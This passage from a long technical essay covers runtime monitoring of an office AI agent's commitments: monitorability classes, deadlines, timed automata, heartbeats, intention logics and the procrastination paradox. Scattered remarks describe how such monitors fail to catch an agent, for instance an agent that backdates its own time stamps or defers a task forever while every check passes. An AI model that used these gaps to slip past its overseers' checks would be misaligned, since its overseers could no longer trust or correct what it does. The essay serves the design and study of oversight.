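|---|---|---|---|
| neither approval nor payment | waiting, accepts | waiting, accepts | open |
| approval first | approved, accepts | trap, rejects | kept |
| payment first | trap, rejects | paid, accepts | broken |

On the office log, this monitor reports "open" until 09:05 and "kept" from then on. The same construction works for □(request → ◇answer), but neither machine ever rejects a log in that case, so the monitor reports "open" forever.

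The finished monitor also shows whether the commitment is monitorable. It is not monitorable if a log can lead to an open state from which no verdict can be reached. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, calls such a state a "?-trap", and Ferrando and Cardoso relabel exactly these states "give up". Searching the monitor for them takes polynomial time in its size.

The machine's size is a problem. A Büchi automaton can be exponentially larger than its formula, and making it deterministic can add a second exponential increase. For a formula of length n, the size can grow on the scale of 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which exceeds four billion at n = 5. Ferrando and Cardoso reply that the formulas people write are usually short. Once the machine exists, it processes each event in a single step.

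An algorithm can decide monitorability without building the whole machine, but Bauer and Bollig differ on how much memory this saves. Bauer announced an algorithm that needs only polynomial memory for both formulas and automata. Bollig reports that bound only for automata, and credits it to a 2015 paper by Diekert, Anca Muscholl and Igor Walukiewicz. For formulas in the logic used here, Bollig gives exponential memory as the upper bound. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory. The exact complexity for formulas is best treated as unsettled, and a quick test based on the wording of a rule is unlikely.

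### Working without the large machine

For many simple rules, a monitor doesn't need an automaton. *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the formula directly on the log, in time proportional to the length of the log times the length of the formula. This gives the right verdicts if the formula is refutable or confirmable and every log that is enough for a verdict contains all the information needed to evaluate the formula.

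Whether a log containing the report is enough to confirm a rule depends on how the rule is written. It is enough for ◇report, which says that the agent files the report at some point. The rule "at some point the agent files the report, and at the next moment it is either idle or not idle" means the same thing, but a direct evaluation needs one more event to confirm it. The method doesn't cover mixed commitments, such as A and B together, unless the office splits them into parts.

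A second technique, formula progression, rewrites the formula after each event into whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy. ◇report stays unchanged until the agent files the report, when it becomes "true" and the monitor can stop. Amjad and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the three verdicts, as long as the monitor recognises every formula that has become true or false in all cases. Recognising them all can take a lot of computation. Tools in practice use simpler rules to simplify formulas, so they may reach a verdict late.

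In the same paper, Amjad and colleagues show that the three-valued logic can be defined part by part, as ordinary logic is. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart had concluded that it could not, because two open verdicts joined by "or" can give "kept" or "open". That example shows only that the verdict on a formula can't always be worked out from the verdicts on its parts. Amjad and colleagues' definition instead gives each formula two sets. One contains its good prefixes and all the runs that keep it, and the other contains its bad prefixes and all the runs that break it.

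To join two formulas with "or", Amjad and colleagues merge the two sets for "kept" and then add every log whose infinite continuations all lie in the merged set. For "the agent files the report at some point, or it never does", the 09:25 log is in neither original set, but each of its infinite continuations is in one or the other, so they add the log and the verdict is "kept". Because the infinite runs alone determine which logs belong to each set, Amjad and colleagues regard the three-valued logic as a more detailed presentation of ordinary temporal logic.

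### An event that never happens

The main objection to the wider view is that a commitment can become monitorable without becoming any easier to check. Suppose the office changes C to read:

(C⁺) Answer every request eventually, unless the company at some point releases the agent from all its duties.

C⁺ is monitorable because any log can be extended with a release, and the extended log is a good prefix. But if the company never releases the agent, the monitor will report "open" every day, just as it did for C, and will be no better at detecting an unanswered request. The same construction works for any commitment, so calling a commitment monitorable guarantees little. Amjad and colleagues use the construction to show that some monitorable commitments are not finite combinations of refutable and confirmable ones.

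Bollig writes that it is always worth continuing to monitor a monitorable commitment, because a definitive verdict may still be reached. This overstates the case for monitoring C⁺, because the definition of monitorability requires only that a verdict be possible and treats every conceivable sequence of events as equally relevant. The geometric test has the same weakness, since a frontier with an empty interior is small in one sense but may contain every run the agent will ever produce.

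The office would need knowledge about the agent or its surroundings that the log does not contain to rule out artificial examples like C⁺ by deleting events that never occur. Ordinary commitments also raise the same problem. A and B together are monitorable only because of A, so somebody who reads "monitorable" on the label may rely on the monitor to notice a missing report, which it will never do.

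### What a monitor guarantees

Aceto and colleagues answer the objection by classifying monitors according to their guarantees. They assume that a monitor bases each verdict on a finite log and never takes a verdict back. A monitor for P may then be

- *sound*, if its verdicts are never wrong;
- *informative*, if there is at least one run on which it reaches a verdict;
- *persistently informative*, if it can still reach a verdict after every log;
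- *partially complete*, if it reports every violation or reports every fulfilment;
- *complete*, if it reports both.

A monitor must be sound, but soundness alone is worth little, since a monitor that never gives a verdict is sound for every commitment. A commitment has a sound and informative monitor exactly if it is weakly monitorable, and a sound and persistently informative one exactly if it is monitorable. Requiring a sound monitor to be partially complete leads back to the refutable and the confirmable commitments. The strict view and the wider view therefore differ in what they require of a monitor.

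*An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*, a longer version of the work by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, further divides informative monitors by which verdict they can reach. This shows the problem with C⁺, whose monitor can always still report that the agent has kept the commitment but can never report that the agent has broken it. The monitor for A and B together can always still report a violation but can never report that the agent has kept both commitments.

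The longer version also says when each guarantee is appropriate. A monitor has to catch every violation if it checks the input that an untrusted supplier sends to a critical component. If it is one of several ways of finding bugs, a weaker guarantee may be enough. For the office, A needs a monitor that catches every unapproved payment, and such a monitor is possible.

Havelund and Peled sort commitments in a similar way, by whether violations always, sometimes or never show in a finite log, and whether fulfilments do. This gives three classes for violations and three for fulfilments, and every commitment belongs to one of each. A commitment is refutable if its violations always show in a finite log, and it is a liveness commitment if they never do. It is confirmable if its fulfilments always show.

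| Commitment | Violations show in a log | Fulfilments show in a log | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | always | never | monitorable |
| B | never | always | monitorable |
| C | never | never | none |
| E | always | always | completely monitorable |
| A and B together | sometimes | never | monitorable |
| ¬pay U approval | sometimes | always | monitorable |
| ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ □p | sometimes | sometimes | monitorable |
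| □◇a ∨ ○b | never | sometimes | weakly monitorable |
| C⁺ | never | sometimes | monitorable |

The last two rows have the same answers but different grades. For □◇a ∨ ○b, no verdict can be reached after the second event, whereas for C⁺ a verdict always remains possible. The six classes record whether verdicts exist and the grades record whether they remain reachable, so neither classification replaces the other. In practice the six classes are the more informative label, because the office can use them to see which kind of verdict to expect. Peled and Havelund had earlier supplied algorithms that determine which verdicts are possible, both before and during monitoring.

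Aceto and colleagues also found a mistake in a widely cited definition. Falcone et al. had proposed a test that requires a monitor to give two finite sequences different verdicts whenever one keeps P and the other does not, with each judged as a complete run. They claimed that the commitments that pass are exactly the refutable ones, the confirmable ones, or both kinds together, depending on which verdicts the monitor may use.

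The test gives the wrong answer when no such pair exists. "Success occurs infinitely often" is false of every finite sequence, and "the run is finite" is true of every finite sequence, so in both cases there is nothing to compare and the commitment passes automatically, although it is neither refutable nor confirmable. Bauer reports that Falcone and colleagues also at first identified the monitorable commitments with the finite combinations of refutable and confirmable ones, and later corrected the mistake themselves.

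### If the run may simply stop

So far every run has been infinite, with the clock ticking on after the agent's last action. In their longer paper, Aceto and colleagues call it potentially unrealistic to assume that a system never stalls or falls silent. If a run can stop, any log could be the whole run. A log is then good only if the commitment is kept whether the run stops there or continues in any way, finitely or infinitely, and bad only if the commitment is broken in all those cases.

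Almost no commitment can earn the highest grade once the empty log may be a complete run. Suppose a monitor is complete for P. If the empty run keeps P, the monitor must give that verdict before any event occurs. The verdict is irrevocable and every run starts from the empty log, so every run must keep P. By the same argument, if the empty run breaks P, every run must break it. The only completely monitorable commitments are therefore the one that every run keeps and the one that no run keeps.

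Suppose the record, clock included, may stop for good at 09:25, and the office counts that as a failure to file the report. A run that stops there breaks E, but the log at 09:25 is not a bad prefix, because the day might also go on and the agent might file in time. The monitor can still confirm E when a report is filed before the deadline, but it can no longer catch every violation.

Some commitments no longer meet even the weak grade if the system may stop. In a system where only one event, a, is possible and every run is infinite, the commitment "a happens forever" is certain to be kept before anything is logged. But if the system may stop, no number of a's in the log can confirm or refute the commitment, because the system might stop later or continue forever.

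The remedy is to show the monitor where a run ends. Havelund and Peled mention that one can pad a finished run with an endless series of end-of-execution events. A monitor that knows runs are finite and can see where they end can give a verdict on every commitment at that point. A steady clock partly solves the problem for the office, because a reader who can see time passing in the log can tell an agent that does nothing from a record that has broken off.

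### Provisional verdicts

Under the wider view, a monitor can only report C as "open". Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore also proposed a variant called RV-LTL, which replaces "open" with a provisional verdict. The monitor evaluates the run as if it ended at this point, using the temporal logic for finite sequences, and reports "presumably kept" or "presumably broken". The final verdicts are unchanged.

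Provisional verdicts add nothing for refutable commitments, which are presumably kept on every open log, or for confirmable commitments, which are presumably broken on every open log. They add information only for commitments outside these two classes. For example, an agent might be required either to work forever or to keep working or waiting until it hands over. While the agent has only worked, the commitment is presumably kept. Once the agent has waited, the commitment is presumably broken until the agent hands over.

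The drawback is that a provisional verdict may change with the next event. Falcone et al. have a version with four verdicts under which every commitment counts as monitorable. Aceto and colleagues object that this doesn't guarantee ever reaching a final verdict. For example, "from some point on, only successes" counts as monitorable, although no sound monitor can reach a final verdict on it.

Amjad and colleagues use a light that alternates forever between on and off to show how arbitrary the provisional verdicts can be. The commitment is that the light is on infinitely often, □◇On. A finite sequence satisfies this formula exactly when the light is on at the last moment. The monitor therefore switches between "presumably kept" and "presumably broken" at every step, although the light keeps the commitment. A light that has just come on after being off for a year would get the verdict "presumably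 kept".

RV-LTL doesn't help with C either. In the run from the previous section in which some request is always waiting, it gives the verdict "presumably broken" throughout, although the agent answers every request. An agent that ignored request 1 forever and answered all the others would get the same verdicts.

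## The view that an undated promise needs a deadline

A simpler remedy is to change the promise. C requires the agent to answer every request eventually, and D requires it to answer within 10 minutes. On this view, the office should drop C and keep D, perhaps with a longer limit, and in general should replace "eventually" with "within d".

Besides making a promise checkable, a deadline can express what the promise's writers meant. *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications*, by Heim and Dimitrova, studies programs that construct a controller automatically from written rules. In its example, the front door of an office building must stay locked at night and unlocked otherwise, and it should eventually open if there is a fire. If a fire breaks out at night, the resulting controller opens the door at the start of the day. The people who wrote "eventually" meant "soon",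 but the controller has kept every rule, so even a perfect monitor would find no violation.

### Why bounded response is refutable

Rules like D are technically called bounded response. Alur, Feder and Henzinger (1996), in *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality*, give "every p-state is followed by a q-state within 3 time units" as the typical case. D is refutable because any run that breaks it can be recognized as a violation once the time limit passes without the required response.

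1. In this run some request arrives at a time t, and the agent does not answer it by t + 10 minutes.
2. Time advances past every limit, so the run has an entry with a time later than t + 10.
3. Let u be the log that ends with the first such entry. Time stamps never go backwards, so u contains everything that happened up to t + 10, and no answer to the request is among it.
4. Any continuation of u adds only entries later than t + 10, which is too late. So u is a bad prefix.

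For request 2, t is 09:10, and step 2 needs the clock reading logged at 09:25. D still cannot be confirmed, because another request can always arrive.

*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) proves the same results for several timed logics and shows the effect of a second time limit. In one of its rules, only requests that arrive between minutes 1 and 3 need an answer, and the answer must come 2 to 5 minutes after the request. The monitor has a verdict in every case by minute 8. "Answer each of today's requests within 10 minutes" is the same kind of rule. A commitment is completely monitorable whenever all the "always", "eventually" and "until" operators in its formula have time limits, however deeply the operators are nested.

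### The assumption that time advances

The proof relied on the clock in steps 2 and 3. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) accounts for this reliance by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. Henzinger's doctoral thesis, *The Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (1991), gives the argument at length.

Let Φ be the set of runs that we regard as possible. A commitment P is

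- *refutable relative to Φ* if every run in Φ that breaks P has a prefix that no run in Φ can extend while keeping P;
- *a liveness commitment relative to Φ* if every prefix of a run in Φ can be extended to a run in Φ that keeps P.

If Φ contains every sequence of entries, these are the definitions from 1985. The status of D depends on what Φ assumes about time stamps:

| Assumption about time stamps | Status of D | Reason |
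|---|---|---|
| none | liveness | an answer with an earlier time stamp can repair any log |
| they never go backwards | neither refutable nor liveness | some logs are beyond repair, but a stopped clock leaves others open forever |
| they also pass every point in time | refutable | the four steps above |

In the middle row, no continuation of the log at 09:25 can satisfy D, so D is not a liveness commitment. But a run can also break D without any prefix showing it. Suppose a request arrives at 09:10 and every later entry is also stamped 09:10. The agent never answers, which breaks D, yet after any prefix an answer stamped 09:10 would still be on time. The same can happen with a clock that keeps moving, if its readings get ever closer to 09:20 but never reach it. Henzinger's thesis calls such behaviour "Zeno", after the philosopher's paradoxes of motion.

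A refutable commitment stays refutable under stronger assumptions. Henzinger proves that a commitment refutable relative to one set of runs is refutable relative to every smaller set, so A stays refutable whatever the office assumes about time. D becomes refutable as the assumptions get stronger.

The assumption that time eventually passes every point is also a liveness commitment, because no finite log can show that a clock will run forever. A deadline therefore moves the uncheckable part of the promise from the agent to the clock. This is usually an improvement, since the office can test and replace a clock much more easily than an agent. However, the agent must not be able to write its own time stamps. If it can backdate its answers, the first row of the table applies, and D has no bad prefixes.

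Henzinger concludes that people who prove programs correct can write bounded response as a liveness rule, which is often more intuitive, and prove it with safety methods, which are often simpler.

### When the agent falls silent

The office could require an answer within 10 further events instead of by a set time, but this works only if events keep coming. If they do, the proof still holds with positions in the log in place of times. Suppose instead that the log records only requests and the agent's own actions, and nothing happens after request 2. No further event reaches the monitor, so it reports "open" at 09:25 and would still report it a year later. The alarm would never go off, even if the agent had stopped working altogether.

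Counting events also fails when the office is busy. If ten new requests arrive in the second after request 2, the deadline passes before the agent could reasonably have answered.

With a clock reading, the log can show that no answer had come by 09:20, so a missing answer can count as evidence. A heartbeat, an entry that a separate process writes at regular intervals, does the same. If a heartbeat comes every minute, ten of them after request 2 without an answer show that the agent is late, even if it has done nothing. The heartbeat must come from outside the agent, because otherwise a crash would stop both. If the monitor has its own clock, it can also check the heartbeat, since "a heartbeat arrives at least every two minutes" is another rule with a deadline.

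### Every complete check has a fixed limit

E is completely monitorable and has a deadline. It turns out that, in a suitable log, every completely monitorable commitment has one.

**Theorem 3.** If only finitely many kinds of event exist, then for every completely monitorable commitment P there is a number k such that every log of k events is a good or a bad prefix for P.

To prove this, suppose no such k exists. Then there are open logs of every length, so there are infinitely many open logs. Only finitely many events can come first, so at least one event, a₁, begins infinitely many of these logs. By the same argument, infinitely many of the open logs that begin with a₁ share a second event, a₂. Repeating this step gives an infinite run a₁a₂a₃…, each of whose prefixes begins infinitely many open logs.

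None of these prefixes can be good or bad, because every extension of a good or bad prefix has the same verdict as the prefix and so cannot be open. The run therefore never reaches a verdict, which contradicts the assumption that P is completely monitorable.

*Variations on Safety* (Kupferman, 2014) takes this result from topology and shows how to calculate a limit, drawing on Kupferman's earlier work with Moshe Vardi, *On Bounded Specifications*. Take a Büchi automaton with m states for the commitment and one with n states for its negation. Both are refutable here, so we can let every state be accepting. Suppose a log of m × n events is still open. Each automaton can then read the whole log. Only m × n pairs of states exist, so the two automata must be in the same pair at two different points in the log. If the events between those points repeat forever, both automata accept the resulting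 run, which would both keep and break the commitment. This is impossible, so the monitor needs at most m × n events.

The theorem fails if there are infinitely many kinds of event. Suppose the agent must begin by announcing a whole number n and then file the report within n further events. Every run can be judged after finitely many events, but the agent can always announce a larger number, so no single k is enough events to judge every run.

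The monitor reaches a verdict on E by a fixed time but not within a fixed number of entries, because a busy agent can make any number of entries before 17:00 on Friday. The two limits coincide if the log has exactly one entry per minute and each entry is one of finitely many possible summaries of that minute. In such a log, k entries cover k minutes, and a commitment is completely monitorable exactly when it has a deadline for the verdict.

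D has no such overall deadline, but each request has one, so the monitor can be small. Kupferman calls a commitment k-checkable if a run satisfies it exactly when every stretch of k consecutive entries is on a list of allowed stretches. With one entry per minute, D is 11-checkable if any answer counts for all the requests waiting at that time. A monitor needs to store only the last 11 entries, and many rules of this kind can share the same memory. Amara and colleagues point out that when entries don't come at fixed one-minute intervals, a rule that also sets a minimum wait may need unlimited memory, since any number of requests can arrive within the window.

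### Verdicts that change with the clock

*Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) defines a monitor's observation as a pair (ρ, t), where ρ is the list of time-stamped events so far and t is the current time, which may be later than the last event. The verdict depends on all the ways events could continue from t onwards.

Their worked example is the formula

◇≤10 a ∧ □≤20 ¬b,

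which requires an a within the first 10 minutes and no b in the first 20. In the office, a could be a message that the agent has started work, b a payment, and c any other action.

| Events so far | Current time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| a at 3 | 4 | open |
| a at 11 | 11 | broken |
| a at 3, c at 7 | 7 | open |
| a at 3, c at 7 | 13 | open |
| a at 3, c at 7, b at 12 | 12 | broken |
| a at 3, c at 7 | 22 | kept |
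| a at 3, c at 7, c at 22 | 22 | kept |

The log contains the same two events throughout, a at minute 3 and c at minute 7, but the verdict is open at minutes 7 and 13 and "kept" at minute 22. The verdict changed only because the period in which a payment would have broken the rule had ended.

Grosen and colleagues describe rules as timed automata to decide in advance whether a rule is worth monitoring. Timed automata are finite-state machines with stopwatches that they can reset and compare with whole numbers. If requests come one at a time, an automaton for D would start a stopwatch when a request arrives and enter a trap state if the stopwatch passes 10 before an answer comes.

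A timed automaton is deterministic if every timed log allows exactly one path through it. For deterministic automata, an algorithm can decide whether the rule is weakly monitorable and whether it is monitorable:

1. Find all states from which the automaton accepts no run. In these the verdict is "broken".
2. Do the same for the negation, which has the same states and transitions. In these the verdict is "kept".
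3. Work backwards to find every state from which a verdict is reachable. The rule is weakly monitorable if the starting state is one of them.
4. The remaining states are those in which the log is ugly. Work backwards from these, and call the rule monitorable if the starting state cannot reach any of them.

The stopwatches can show infinitely many values, but the algorithm can group them into finitely many ranges. The version published in August 2025 had a mistake in the last step, which Grosen and colleagues corrected in October. That step checked whether the agent could reach a state that ruled out "broken" and a state that ruled out "kept". These can be two different states, each of which still allows the other verdict, so the step has to check whether the agent can reach a single state that rules out both.

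For nondeterministic timed automata, no algorithm can decide either question. The proof uses an older result that no algorithm can determine whether such an automaton accepts every run. A monitor would have to determine this to give even its first verdict, because it must report "kept" on the empty log exactly when the automaton accepts every run.

This matters less in practice because a monitor can be computed when automata for both the rule and its negation are available. A formula in the timed logic of Alur, Feder and Henzinger provides both, because it can be negated. That logic allows "within 10 minutes" but excludes "exactly 10 minutes later", which would make it undecidable whether a formula can be satisfied. Grosen and colleagues leave open whether monitorability is decidable when both automata are given.

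Besides reporting "open", these monitors can give the least time that must pass before each verdict becomes possible. Suppose the rule is that b must happen between minutes 20 and 40, and the monitor has seen only an a at minute 5.1. It cannot report "kept" for at least another 14.9 minutes or "broken" for at least another 34.9, so there is no point in checking before the first 14.9 minutes have passed. If both waits are infinite, the office can switch the monitor off. A similar calculation gives the least number of further events needed for each verdict. Algorithms can compute both figures for deterministic automata.

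These figures measure how soon a verdict could come, though one may never come. For B, the wait for "kept" is always zero, even for an agent that never files the report, because the agent could file it at any moment.

Amara and colleagues object to the definition of monitorability used in this work, which has the weakness already seen in C⁺. Suppose the agent must acknowledge every request within 5 minutes and answer it at some later point. This rule counts as monitorable under the definition because the agent could always fail to acknowledge the next request, but an agent that acknowledges every request and answers none would never be caught. A deadline therefore helps only with the part of the promise it applies to.

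### Deadlines without a number

A weaker commitment than D would be that some limit exists, without saying what it is:

(C*) There is a number k such that the agent answers every request within k minutes.

Prompt linear temporal logic (Prompt-LTL) can express promises like this. It adds an operator that *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2018) describes as the ordinary "eventually" with a bounded scope. *Prompt Delay* (2016) defines the operator as true at a position, for a given bound k, if its argument holds there or within the next k steps. The same k applies throughout the run.

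C* is stronger than C. An agent that takes one minute over the first request, two over the second, three over the third and so on answers everything and keeps C, but it breaks C* because its delays grow without limit. Alur and Henzinger (1998), in *Finitary Fairness*, give a similar example with two processes, l and r, that share one processor. In the schedule

l r l l r l l l r l l l l r …

both processes get infinitely many turns, which is the usual meaning of fairness, but r has to wait longer each time. Their stricter notion, finitary fairness, requires that some bound on the waiting exists for each run.

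C* is still as uncheckable as C. The argument that left C open on every log also applies to C*, with one addition. If the agent answers every outstanding request and no more arrive, there are only finitely many delays, so the longest one can serve as k. Alur and Henzinger similarly extend any finite schedule to a bounded one, and conclude that finitary fairness is still a liveness property.

C* is the union of the commitments "within 1 minute", "within 2 minutes" and so on. Each is a closed set, but a union of infinitely many closed sets need not be closed. A monitor can refute "within k minutes" for any particular k, but there is always a larger k it has not yet refuted.

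An unnamed bound can still be useful as an assumption in a proof. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that, with ordinary fairness alone, processes that communicate without a common clock cannot be guaranteed to reach agreement if even one of them may fail. Alur and Henzinger show that under finitary fairness such processes can reach agreement despite any number of failures. Their algorithm works even when the bound's value is unknown, but a monitor needs that value.

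### Deadlines that move

Suppose the agent has 10 minutes to answer each request but can give itself another 10 at any time before the deadline, as often as it likes. A monitor can catch an agent that lets a deadline pass without answering or extending it. But an agent could also keep extending the deadline forever and never answer, and the office has to decide whether that breaks the rule.

Under the strict reading, an agent that keeps extending its deadline and never answers has broken the rule. The rule is then not refutable, because after any number of extensions the agent could still answer. Under the lenient reading, such an agent has kept the rule, and the rule is refutable. The lenient reading is the closure of the strict one, in the sense of Theorem 1. It is what a monitor can enforce, but it does not require the agent to answer, which is the one thing the office wanted from the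 promise.

Limiting the number of extensions solves the problem. With at most three extensions of 10 minutes each, the final deadline is 40 minutes after the request. Every violation then leaves a bad prefix, because the agent either misses an earlier deadline without extending it or reaches the 40-minute limit without answering.

The length of the extensions also matters. If the agent may extend only once, but by any number of minutes, every request still has a final deadline once the agent has announced it. Nobody can say beforehand how late that deadline might be, as in the example of the agent that announces a number n. If the agent may extend "until further notice", a single extension makes the promise undated again. Even an unlimited number of extensions leaves the promise with a latest possible deadline if their total length has a limit, for example if each one is half as long as the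 one before.

### The case for leaving the promise undated

A deadline changes what the agent has promised. If the agent answers request 2 at 09:30, it has permanently broken D, although the answer may be just as useful as it would have been at 09:19. Under C, the late answer counts as much as a prompt one. A deadline may also encourage delay, because an agent that answers in the tenth minute does as well under D as one that answers in the first.

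There may also be no sensible deadline to choose. In *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009) observe that it may be impossible to fix a response time because the achievable bound is usually unknown. In *Finitary Winning in Omega-Regular Games*, also from 2009, they name robustness and simplicity as the main strengths of the undated formulation. Splitting one step into two changes the meaning of a rule that counts steps, but not of one that says "eventually". Heim and Dimitrova, who want deadlines, also grant that "eventually" helps avoid over-specification.

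Alur and Henzinger explain why the abstraction is sound. A program's processes may take turns on one processor under many schedulers, or run on several processors at different speeds. If a proof assumes only that every process eventually gets a turn, the result holds for all reasonable schedulers and speeds. A proof that assumed a turn every 10 milliseconds would cover far fewer systems.

This is a good argument for using "eventually" in proofs about programs, where the person writing the proof can reason about every run to its end. It does not help a monitor, which has only the beginning of one run. Alur and Henzinger also point out that any real scheduler without random choices has finitely many states and must therefore put a bound on "eventually". In such cases a number exists even if nobody has worked it out. (Where chance is involved, there may be only a probabilistic limit.)

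The objection is stronger when the agent depends on others. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) notes that if scheduling can delay a process without limit, nobody can in general guarantee that it responds promptly. An office agent that needs a manager's approval before it can answer has the same problem. If only the agent had a deadline, the manager's delay would count as the agent's failure. The office could give the manager a deadline too, or start the agent's 10 minutes when the approval arrives.

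A promise with a loose deadline can still be refuted, so the office can set a deadline without knowing the exact bound. A promise to answer "within a month" is as refutable as one to answer "within 10 minutes", but the monitor needs a month to detect a missing answer. The office has to weigh the harm of treating useful late work as a violation against the harm of learning about a failure late, and the theory of monitoring doesn't determine how long the deadline should be.

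The office can make the choice of deadline matter less by setting two, say 10 minutes and a day. An answer at 09:30 then misses the shorter deadline but meets the longer one, so a reader of the record can tell a late answer from a missing one. The office can also keep C as a statement of what it ultimately wants, as long as nobody expects the monitor to check it.

A shorter deadline or a reward for early answers would address the worry that the agent will delay until the last minute. Choosing C would not, because C allows the agent to wait for any finite time, even ten years.

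## The view that an agent can be built not to defer forever

Because B sets no deadline, the agent may put the report off for any finite number of days, but not forever. An agent that never files the report breaks B, just as an agent that makes an unapproved payment breaks A, even though no finite log can prove that it broke B.

The office cannot tell from either fact whether its agent would ever choose the run in which it never delivers the report. That depends on how the agent reasons. If designers can build an agent that won't defer forever, the office can leave the agent's promises without deadlines and rely on the design. Researchers have tried to say what such a design requires, first in logics of intention and later in work on agents that reason about their own successors.

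### Goals that an agent may not simply drop

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, describe an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it may drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restates the definition before proposing repairs to the theory. An agent has p as a persistent goal if

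- it has the goal that p, which is false now, become true later;
- it believes that p is false now;
- it will not give up this goal before it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

The last condition restricts when the agent may drop the goal, so an agent that never drops it meets the condition. Cohen and Levesque therefore assume that the agent eventually drops every such goal. They call this assumption "no infinite persistence" and write it as ◇¬GOAL(LATER p), where LATER p means that p is false now and true at some later moment.

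The assumption implies that an agent's persistent goal p will be true at some point, provided the agent is never wrong when it believes p and does not come to believe that p is impossible before it drops the goal. By the assumption, the agent eventually drops the goal. By the definition, it must first have believed that p was true or that p was impossible. The conditions rule out the second belief, so it believed p, and since it is never wrong about this, p was true.

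Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, objected that the theorem proves far too much. Singh could have the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, should stand on top of Mount Everest. He could always be right about whether Kohl was there, and never conclude that Kohl would not get there. The theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the summit, even though neither of them has tried to get him there.

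The mistake is the assumption of "no infinite persistence". If Kohl stays at home and Singh meets all the other conditions, Singh keeps the goal forever, and the assumption excludes exactly that run. Kohl then reaches the summit in every remaining run, as the theorem states. Creel reports that Singh also found a fairness assumption missing. Under that assumption, an agent that keeps attempting an action eventually succeeds, but it would still have to make the attempts.

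### An axiom against infinite deferral

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, take beliefs, goals and intentions as separate basic notions. Their agents face a future that branches. "Inevitable" means on every branch, and "optional" means on at least one. They describe three strategies for keeping an intention to bring about φ:

| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until |
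|---|---|
| blind | it believes φ |
| single-minded | it believes φ, or no longer believes that φ is possible |
| open-minded | it believes φ, or no longer has φ as a goal |

If a fire destroys the only copy of the figures for the report, a blindly committed agent still intends to file the report, while a single-minded agent may stop. If the client merely loses interest, the single-minded agent carries on, while an open-minded agent that adopts the client's wishes as its goals may stop.

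In symbols, blind commitment is

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) W BEL(φ)).

W is the weak "until" from the first section, so this formula also lets an intention last forever without result. Rao and Georgeff exclude that with an axiom that they title "No Infinite Deferral":

INTEND(φ) → inevitable ◇¬INTEND(φ).

Despite its name, the axiom requires only that an intention eventually end. An agent that intends at 09:00 to file the report and loses interest at 09:01 satisfies it. So does an agent that forms the intention every morning and drops it every evening, forever. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), a handbook chapter on these systems, confirms that the axiom leaves open whether the agent fulfils the intention or gives it up for some other reason. The axiom also applies to intentions that ought to last. An agent that intends never to pay without approval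 would eventually have to give up that intention, unless the axiom covers only intentions to act, as Rao and Georgeff suggest.

The axiom is more useful when combined with a commitment strategy. A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes φ, and the axiom rules out keeping the intention forever, so the agent must eventually believe φ. If that belief is true, the agent has succeeded. A single-minded agent reaches the same result if it continues to believe that φ is possible until it believes φ, and an open-minded agent does so if it keeps φ as a goal until then.

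Rao and Georgeff were not satisfied with these theorems, because the results hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, and because an agent cannot enforce the extra conditions on the single-minded and open-minded strategies. They therefore proved that a single-minded agent also comes to believe φ if it performs only intended actions and keeps believing that φ is achievable while performing them.

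But the proof still relies on the axiom. Without it, an agent could intend to file the report but form and carry out a further intention each day to tidy its folders, rightly believing each evening that it can still file. This agent performs only intended actions and loses no beliefs. Only the axiom excludes it, by requiring its intention to file to end, and nothing in the theory connects the tidying with the report. The axiom gives designers a requirement but no method for meeting it.

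A monitor could not check the axiom either, even if the log recorded the agent's intentions. On a single run, "whenever the agent has this intention, it later lacks it" is equivalent to "the agent lacks this intention infinitely often", written □◇¬INTEND(φ). No finite log can confirm or refute that formula.

Meyer and colleagues prefer the account of persistence in KARO, a logic built around actions, in which an agent cannot remove an action from its agenda while it knows that it can perform the action and that the result is one of its goals. They consider this account more concrete and easier to compute because it does not refer to an infinite future. The rule covers single steps, so a log of the agent's agenda and knowledge could show a violation, but an agent can obey the rule by leaving the report on its agenda forever.

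### The procrastination paradox

Even an agent that acts only on valid-looking proofs can defer forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky described how in 2013, and *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a short version. The agent's goal is for somebody to press a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or leave the decision to its successor, which may be the same program one step later.

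Number the agents by step, and let Pₙ be the statement "somebody presses the button at step n or later". Every agent follows the same rule: if it can prove that a later agent will press the button, it does nothing, and otherwise it presses. Agent n reasons as follows:

1. Agent n+1 follows the rule, so it will either press the button or have a proof of Pₙ₊₂.
2. Whatever agent n+1 proves is true.
3. So either agent n+1 presses the button or Pₙ₊₂ is true. In both cases Pₙ₊₁ is true.
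4. This is a proof that a later agent will press the button, so agent n does nothing.

Every agent can reason in this way, so nobody ever presses the button, and every agent has proved something false.

The second step is faulty. If all the agents use the same theory T, the step requires T to prove, for every statement φ, "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that if a theory of this kind proves such a sentence about its own proofs for some φ, it also proves φ. If T proved the sentence for every φ, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

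The agent behaves better without the second step. Suppose T is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, as mathematicians generally believe, it does not prove its own trustworthiness, so agent n never reaches step 3 and presses the button. But the same agent cannot use this kind of argument to justify handing its work to an identical successor, even when that would be perfectly safe. Fallenstein and Soares call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle and warn that a solution must not reintroduce the paradox.

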